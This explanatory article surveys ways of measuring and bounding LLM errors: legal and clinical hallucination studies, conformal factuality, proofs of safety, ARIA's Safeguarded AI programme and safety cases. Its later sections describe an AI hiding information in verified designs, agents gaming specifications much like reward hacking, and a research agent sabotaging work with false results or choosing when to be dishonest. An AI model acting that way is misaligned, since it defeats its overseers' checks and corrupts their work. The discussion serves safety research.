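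The narrow definition is useful because a program can check whether a case exists, and invented cases have led to sanctions against lawyers. But "hallucination-free" suggests much more to a customer, which is the double use that LaCroix and colleagues complain about. Usage also varied within Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools. One executive seemed to mean only invented sources, while another spoke of any response that sounds plausible but is completely false.

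The errors that the narrow definition leaves out are harder to catch. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States*, but the court had held the opposite. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down. A lawyer who only confirmed that these cases exist would miss both mistakes. To find them, the lawyer has to read each case, separate the court's decision from the arguments it describes, and check whether a higher court has overruled the decision.

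### Hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes

A common medical use of LLMs is writing a note from a recorded consultation. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, using GPT-4 and transcripts of mock consultations. They worked for Tortus AI, which has a product of this kind. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, each on 25 transcripts, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

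A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support. An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that was missing from the note. The doctors classed an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44% of errors) |
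| Omissions | 49,590 in transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (17% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but they found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

Most of the definitions in the earlier sections would not count omissions as errors. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, every sentence in the note can still be true, but the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. A strict comparison of states, as in Hex, could still count the omission as an error. TechTarget reports that researchers who studied an AI tool for hospital discharge summaries considered its high omission rate the biggest remaining obstacle.

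The 1.47% rate also depends on counting sentences. Magesh and colleagues count a whole response as hallucinated if it contains one false statement. Their rule would give a rate for the clinical notes between 1.47% and 42%, which is the share of notes containing a hallucination if each hallucination was in a different note. The clinical rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 17% for Lexis+ AI.

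It is also an average over set-ups that differed greatly. One procedure, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Of the best two prompts, one produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. These results are encouraging but uncertain. Even if 11% of notes contained a major omission, a sample of 25 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The researchers also compared prompts on the same consultations, so the best prompts may do worse on new ones.

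Asgari and colleagues describe their best error rates as "sub-human", citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per note written by people. Including minor omissions, the notes from their two best prompts had 3.4 and 2.2 omissions each, so the advantage is modest. Notes written by their own clinicians contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

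### Grading by harm

Asgari and colleagues also graded errors by their possible consequences, using a scale modelled on protocols for certifying medical devices. The lowest of its five levels covers inconvenience or a minor injury to one patient. A single death is "major", and several deaths are "catastrophic". The assessor estimates the risk by combining this grade with a five-level rating of likelihood. The grade doesn't depend on whether an error counts as a hallucination, so an invented dose and a missing allergy receive the same grade if they could do the same harm.

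Its likelihood levels are coarse for software that many doctors use, because "very low" covers anything that happens less than 1% of the time, including an error in one note out of 200.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* found that only two of 11 studies had measured hallucinations or errors. One of these found no invented answers to 60 questions from carers, but the true rate could still be almost 5%.

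Clinical tasks other than note-writing can have much higher error rates. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested six LLMs on decisions about stroke patients. Working alone, the models had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. Dividing the work among several cooperating agents reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%.

### Conformal factuality

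All these studies measure errors after the fact. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead let the user choose an error rate $\alpha$ in advance. Their method deletes doubtful claims from each answer, so that all the remaining claims are correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It works as follows:

1. A program splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score. One way is to have the model answer the question five more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim.
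2. People label the claims in $n$ answers as right or wrong.
3. For each labelled answer, the program finds the *safe threshold*, the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is right. With whole-number scores, this is one more than the score of the highest-scoring wrong claim.
4. The program sorts the $n$ safe thresholds and picks number $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up.
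5. From each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below this threshold.

Suppose we have nine labelled answers, with safe thresholds of 0, 12, 25, 31, 40, 48, 55, 70 and 90, and want all the remaining claims to be right 80% of the time. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, we use the eighth threshold, which is 70. A new answer about Nancy Pelosi contains four claims:

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
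| She was born in Baltimore | 95 | Kept |
| Her father was mayor of Baltimore | 80 | Kept |
| She graduated from Trinity College in Washington | 60 | Deleted, though true |
| She moved to Chicago in 1969 | 35 | Deleted, and false |

The proof is short. The new answer also has a safe threshold, although nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest eight with probability 8/10. In that case it is at most 70, so a cut-off of 70 removes every false claim. In general, if there are no ties,

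$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{all remaining claims are right}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee does not depend on how the LLM works or how good the scores are. It would hold even if the scores were random, but the program would have to delete far more claims. A model's judgement of its own claims can therefore support a valid guarantee even when it is unreliable, because the labelled answers show how far to trust it.

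Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. For short biographies, only about 25% of the original answers were free of errors. The method raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions from Google users, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about as much.

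### Empty answers

An answer with no claims left counts as correct, so a method can meet a strict target largely by deleting answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answering questions using retrieved documents. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported | All answers fully supported or empty |
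|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.4% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 81.0% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 41.3% | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 88.5% | 97.6% |

At the 95% target, the method meets its guarantee, but four out of five users get an empty answer. Among the rest, 11.5% see an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% they might expect. A user would need a guarantee about non-empty answers, which this theorem doesn't provide. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) found a similar trade-off for AI agents that decide what to search for.

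Stricter filtering can lower the share of remaining claims that are right. In the same experiment with Llama, the share of supported claims fell from 90.3% at the 80% target to 86.7% at the 95% target. This can happen when the filter removes true claims but leaves false ones. For example, if one of ten claims is false and the filter removes five true ones, the false share rises from 10% to 20%.

### Average cases and changed conditions

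The guarantee is an average over questions. Suppose 90% of a hospital's questions are routine, and 99% of the filtered answers to them are entirely correct. The other 10% concern rare diseases, and only 9% of those answers are entirely correct. The hospital still meets a 90% target on average, even though 91% of its answers about rare diseases contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation. One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions, but this requires enough labelled cases from every group.

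The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers, whereas a hospital would normally label one set and keep using it. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used sets of 25 labelled answers, the success rate varied between sets with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a hospital that aimed for 80% could easily end up with 71%. More labelled answers would reduce this variation.

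New cases must also resemble the labelled ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough of these false claims to the labelled data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. A hospital would therefore have to label a new set of answers if it switched to a new model, and might have to if its patients changed.

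Finally, the guarantee depends on the quality of the labels. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the score that ranks a claim from the function that determines whether the claim is correct, and treats that function as an oracle. In practice, the oracle may be another language model or a person. The legal graders disagreed on about 15% of responses, so a 95% guarantee based on one grader's labels might not hold under another's.

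### Guaranteeing that nothing important is missing

Deleting claims can replace hallucinations with omissions. Suppose an answer recommends a drug and adds that pregnant women must not take it. If the filter removes only the warning, every remaining claim is true, but the answer is now dangerous. Reasoning has a similar problem, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as factual if each of its claims is factual on its own.

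*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to limit omissions. The program scores each sentence by importance and keeps those above a threshold. It sets the threshold using labelled documents so that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the summary contains at least a share $\beta$ of the important sentences. The summary copies its sentences from the document, which leaves little room for hallucination. If an LLM then rewrites them to read more smoothly, the guarantee no longer applies.

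One of their tests used doctor–patient conversations. With $\alpha$ = 20% and $\beta$ = 80%, the best scoring method removed only 22% of the sentences. There was little to remove, because the conversations averaged about six sentences and GPT-4o mini had labeled 81% of these as important. Since the labels came from a model, the test is weak evidence of what doctors would consider important. The condition also allows a successful summary to omit one important sentence in five, which could be one that mentions an allergy. Kuwahara and colleagues note that real health records can exceed 200,000 words, and they have not tested the method on records that long.

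Deleting everything satisfies Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee, while keeping everything satisfies Kuwahara and colleagues'. A useful clinical summary would have to satisfy both.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies conformal methods to medical question answering. It again splits answers into claims that annotators have marked as correct or incorrect, so a wrong date counts as much as a wrong dose. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works for any definition of a correct claim, so doctors could instead mark a claim as incorrect only if it contains a major error, as Asgari and colleagues define it. The program would then delete fewer harmless claims, and $\alpha$ could depend on the stakes, as the penalties do in Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics.

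Strict targets would still require a lot of labelling. With $n$ labelled cases, the smallest error rate that the method can guarantee without deleting everything is $1/(n+1)$. The 25 notes in each of Asgari and colleagues' experiments would support a guarantee of at most 96%. For a guarantee of 99.9%, doctors would have to check at least 999 notes.

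## Proofs of safety for whole AI systems

The conformal guarantees for medical and legal answers apply only when new questions resemble those that experts have already labelled. They also cover only text, but some AI systems act directly, for example by writing software or running equipment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a stronger assurance for such systems, based on proving that they will stay within stated limits, or at least proving a bound on the probability that they won't.

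They argue that testing alone can't provide this. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also takes a long time to rule out rare failures. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is too generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing the test. For 95% confidence, the car would have to cover about three million miles without a failure, and the result might not hold if other drivers later changed their behaviour.

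### A world model, a specification and a verifier

One of the paper's examples is a system that decides whether a laboratory machine may synthesise a given DNA sequence. Researchers need synthetic DNA to develop medicines, but someone could also use it to make a virus. The proposal has three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically what the system's actions lead to. Here it relates molecular structures to disease.
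- The **safety specification** states which results are acceptable. Here it requires the system to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxic substance.
- The **verifier** checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

Let $\pi$ be the system's policy, $m$ the world model and $\psi$ the specification, which gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this number is the probability that the machine will make a dangerous sequence within a year, and regulators accept at most one in a million. The verifier $V_\psi$ returns a range for the number, and the system passes if

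$$V_\psi(\pi, m) \subseteq [0,\ 10^{-6}]$$

The world model doesn't have to assign a probability to everything. If nobody knows how often customers alter the DNA they receive, the model can allow every rate from 0 to 100%, and the limit must then hold for all of them. (For verifiers that refine their answer over time, the paper's formal definition has the range grow when it should shrink, apparently a misprint.)

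The proof would establish that the system stays within the limit *if* the world behaves as the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of going wrong at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

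### Whether anyone can model the physical world

The most detailed critique is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), which points out that no engineered system has a proof of how it will behave in the physical world. The nearest examples are much narrower. Engineers used a formal tool to show that software bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander fail, but their result didn't cover a faulty transistor or the landing itself. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

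Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect people is to simulate a human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting state. Google researchers produced 1,400 terabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce about 1.4 billion terabytes.

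The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, replies that a model can be *sound* without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would check that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a human body.

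The reply greatly reduces the modelling required. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surface, there would be 90,000 pairs to check, each in a tiny patch of membrane. But the check is sound only if the model never misses an interaction that matters, and some viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell. In an earlier talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

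A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objected that the framework also makes more modest proposals, such as machines that provably can't synthesise *certain* pathogens. The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on which specification one chooses:

| The machine never makes | What the proof has to model | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sequence on a list of known pathogens | The machine's software and hardware | New pathogens, and harmless-looking fragments that a buyer joins together |
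| A virus that can enter human cells | Viral proteins and cell membranes | Toxins, and diseases of crops or animals |
| Anything that could harm people | Human bodies and everything that buyers might do | Nothing, if anyone could write it |

Engineers could plausibly prove the property in the top row with existing methods. Most of the dispute is about how far down the table such proofs are possible.

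### Whether anyone can specify harm

An appendix to the framework defines harm using a causal model that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility for the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose a program recommends a drug that leaves a patient at 0.5, when another drug would have left the patient at 0.7. If the default is 0.6, the recommendation was harmful, but if the default is 0.4, it wasn't. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point". It is exact, but people who disagree about whether the patient was harmed will probably also disagree about the default.

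Dickson doubts that anyone could specify harm for a chatbot. Its output might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. The co-author largely concedes this, saying that natural language is too open for the approach to be a promising way to build safe chatbots. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, where a specification can list the states to avoid, such as a grid frequency outside certain limits.

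This concession excludes many of the LLM uses that the field's other definitions were written for. It also leaves a gap in the framework's own intended scope, which includes AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A reader of the co-author's reply asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to Dickson that engineers can avoid the undecidability results about arbitrary programs by designing systems whose safety is provable. A commenter accepted this for properties of the program itself, such as never running two motors in opposite directions at once, but asked how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. That proof would have to describe the server and every other system the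 program might affect.

The example shows that "safety" can mean protecting a system from the outside world or protecting the world from the system. The first goal requires a specification of the system, which its designers can write, while the second requires a description of whatever in the world the system could damage. Omohundro later explained that he was focusing on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, which is the first and more tractable goal.

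### When the model or the machine is wrong

Because a proof covers only the model, the co-author recommends in reply that the model be checked while the system runs. In one design, an advanced AI controller operates the equipment, with a simpler controller as a backup. The verifier only has to show that, for at least the next two steps, the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, not that the AI controller is safe indefinitely. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

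This is a good solution for a power grid if the sensors and the backup controller work. It is less useful for DNA synthesis, because a backup controller cannot recall a virus that has left the laboratory.

The framework's supporters also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics can then challenge a particular assumption, which is harder to do when a developer reports only that a system passed its tests. But stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true, and a certificate may lead people to trust them more than they should.

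Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. The machine might contain a manufacturing defect or a backdoor, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. The co-author proposes using tamper-resistant hardware together with cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. Dickson expects verification will still require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

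A capable AI system might also hide something harmful in a design that passes the check. The co-author suggests requiring a proof that the design is the only acceptable one. The system could then only supply that design or decline, which would convey at most one bit of information. If 1,023 designs were acceptable, it could supply any of them or decline, which could convey up to ten bits. Most engineering problems have many solutions, so designers would usually have to accept a looser limit on hidden information.

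### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

ARIA has changed both parts of the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme director, explained that frontier models had improved so quickly that it made more sense to develop better tools than to train specialised AI systems to use them. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists the part of the programme for those systems as cancelled. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, another co-author of the framework, reports that ARIA moved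 that part's £18 million to tools. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI risks.

The tools planned for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme include a common mathematical language for describing systems that mix software, physical processes and neural networks, and a database that can require a valid proof before it accepts a new claim. The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA invited funding proposals until 1 July 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

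The revised thesis mostly describes goals, and names no finished AI system with the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Its main evidence of feasibility comes from HACMS, an older American military programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. ARIA's new focus is therefore close to what Dickson expected formal methods to be good for, although Ammann still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices.

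### Checking answers against a written policy

Many companies want something more modest, such as assurance that a chatbot's answers follow company rules. Amazon has sold a service for this, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules, which the customer can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same logic. A conventional program called a solver then works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or does neither.

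Suppose a policy says that employees with at least 12 months' service can take parental leave. If $m$ is the number of months and $e$ means "eligible", there are two plausible translations:

$$m \ge 12 \Rightarrow e \qquad\qquad m \ge 12 \Leftrightarrow e$$

The one-way rule on the left covers only employees who have served long enough. The two-way rule on the right also excludes everyone else.

| Chatbot's answer | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
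|---|---|---|
| After 14 months, you can take leave | Follows | Follows |
| After 14 months, you can't take leave | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| After 8 months, you can't take leave | Neither | Follows |
| After 8 months, you can take leave | Neither | Contradicts |

The solver's verdicts are all logically correct. But the author of the policy almost certainly meant the two-way rule, and with a one-way translation the solver would not identify the last answer as wrong. Errors can also occur when a model translates the chatbot's answer. For example, "You should be fine" might mean that the employee is eligible, or only that they probably are.

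Amazon's service compares several translations and reports when they disagree. This helps catch occasional mistakes, but not a misreading that all the translations share. Baldonado and colleagues warned of this limit in consistency checks.

Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%. This is a best case, and Stechly and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 showed that high accuracy alone doesn't make a checker useful. A customer would need to know what share of wrong answers the service approves, preferably measured on the customer's own policy. Even a perfect check would only show that an answer agrees with the policy, which might be out of date.

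For some software, a specification already exists. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The new program must therefore reproduce any other mistakes in the old one.

For some tasks, a program that has been proved correct can replace a neural network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's method as a short Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that weren't in the training data. The proof covers only the program, so a user who wants a guaranteed answer to 12 + 13 has to run the program instead of the network, unless someone also proves that the two always agree.

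### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the work needed to write proofs was a major obstacle to proving whole AI systems safe. The amount of work is now falling quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported that one day after the proof was discovered, it had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

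People can rely on a machine-checked proof without understanding it or trusting the AI system that wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect. But someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is what people wanted to prove. This is fairly easy for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians have agreed on the statement for decades and can compare it with the Lean version.

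New software has no such agreed statement. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is in order:

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_n$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this condition and is very easy to verify. The developer can rule out that program by adding that the output must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. But a program that sorts correctly and also emails the data to a stranger would still satisfy both conditions.

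An engineer who spent months on a proof would probably notice if the program was useless. An agent that searches for any program with a valid proof may find a useless one first because it is the simplest. The specification then acts like the proxy reward in Skalse and colleagues' work on reward hacking. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

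ARIA wants AI systems to help with this too, by looking for hidden assumptions and surprising cases that a specification allows. An assistant could show the developer the empty list and ask whether it is acceptable. This should catch many mistakes, but it still depends on the assistant finding the important cases and the developer recognising them.

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but he predicted that major help with modelling and specification would come only with superintelligence, if at all. The mathematical results of 2026 support his view on theorem proving but don't settle his prediction about modelling and specification.

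### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. A formal proof can support one step of the argument, while tests or inspections support others. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a safety case with quantified guarantees, which can come from theory, experiments or both.

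In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would train it through debate, in which AI systems argue about an answer and point out flaws in each other's arguments for a human judge. The case depends on four claims:

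1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest during use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Theory is most useful for the second claim, since debate is related to interactive proofs. The first claim needs evidence from training, including evidence that the agent has explored enough strategies, because an agent that deliberately avoids trying a better strategy will never learn it. To support the third claim, the developer would keep training the agent while it is in use.

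The fourth claim depends on the task. If colleagues repeat an experiment, a false result may only waste time, but a single leak of confidential model files can't be undone. An average honesty rate isn't enough for tasks where one failure is irreversible, particularly if the agent can choose when to be dishonest.

Writing the argument out this way also shows how uncertainty accumulates. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%. The institute presented the sketch as a guide to the research a convincing case would require, and identified several problems researchers would have to solve first.

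OpenAI has since begun to adopt safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

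*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes the review process in OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause all the affected training.

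In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach beyond training. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The dissenting report is a sensible addition because the dissenter can question assumptions that no proof checker can test. Its value depends on how freely the dissenter can criticise a colleague's work. Executives of the company that wants to train the model hold the veto. The guidelines also require auditors to have enough access to check the evidence themselves.
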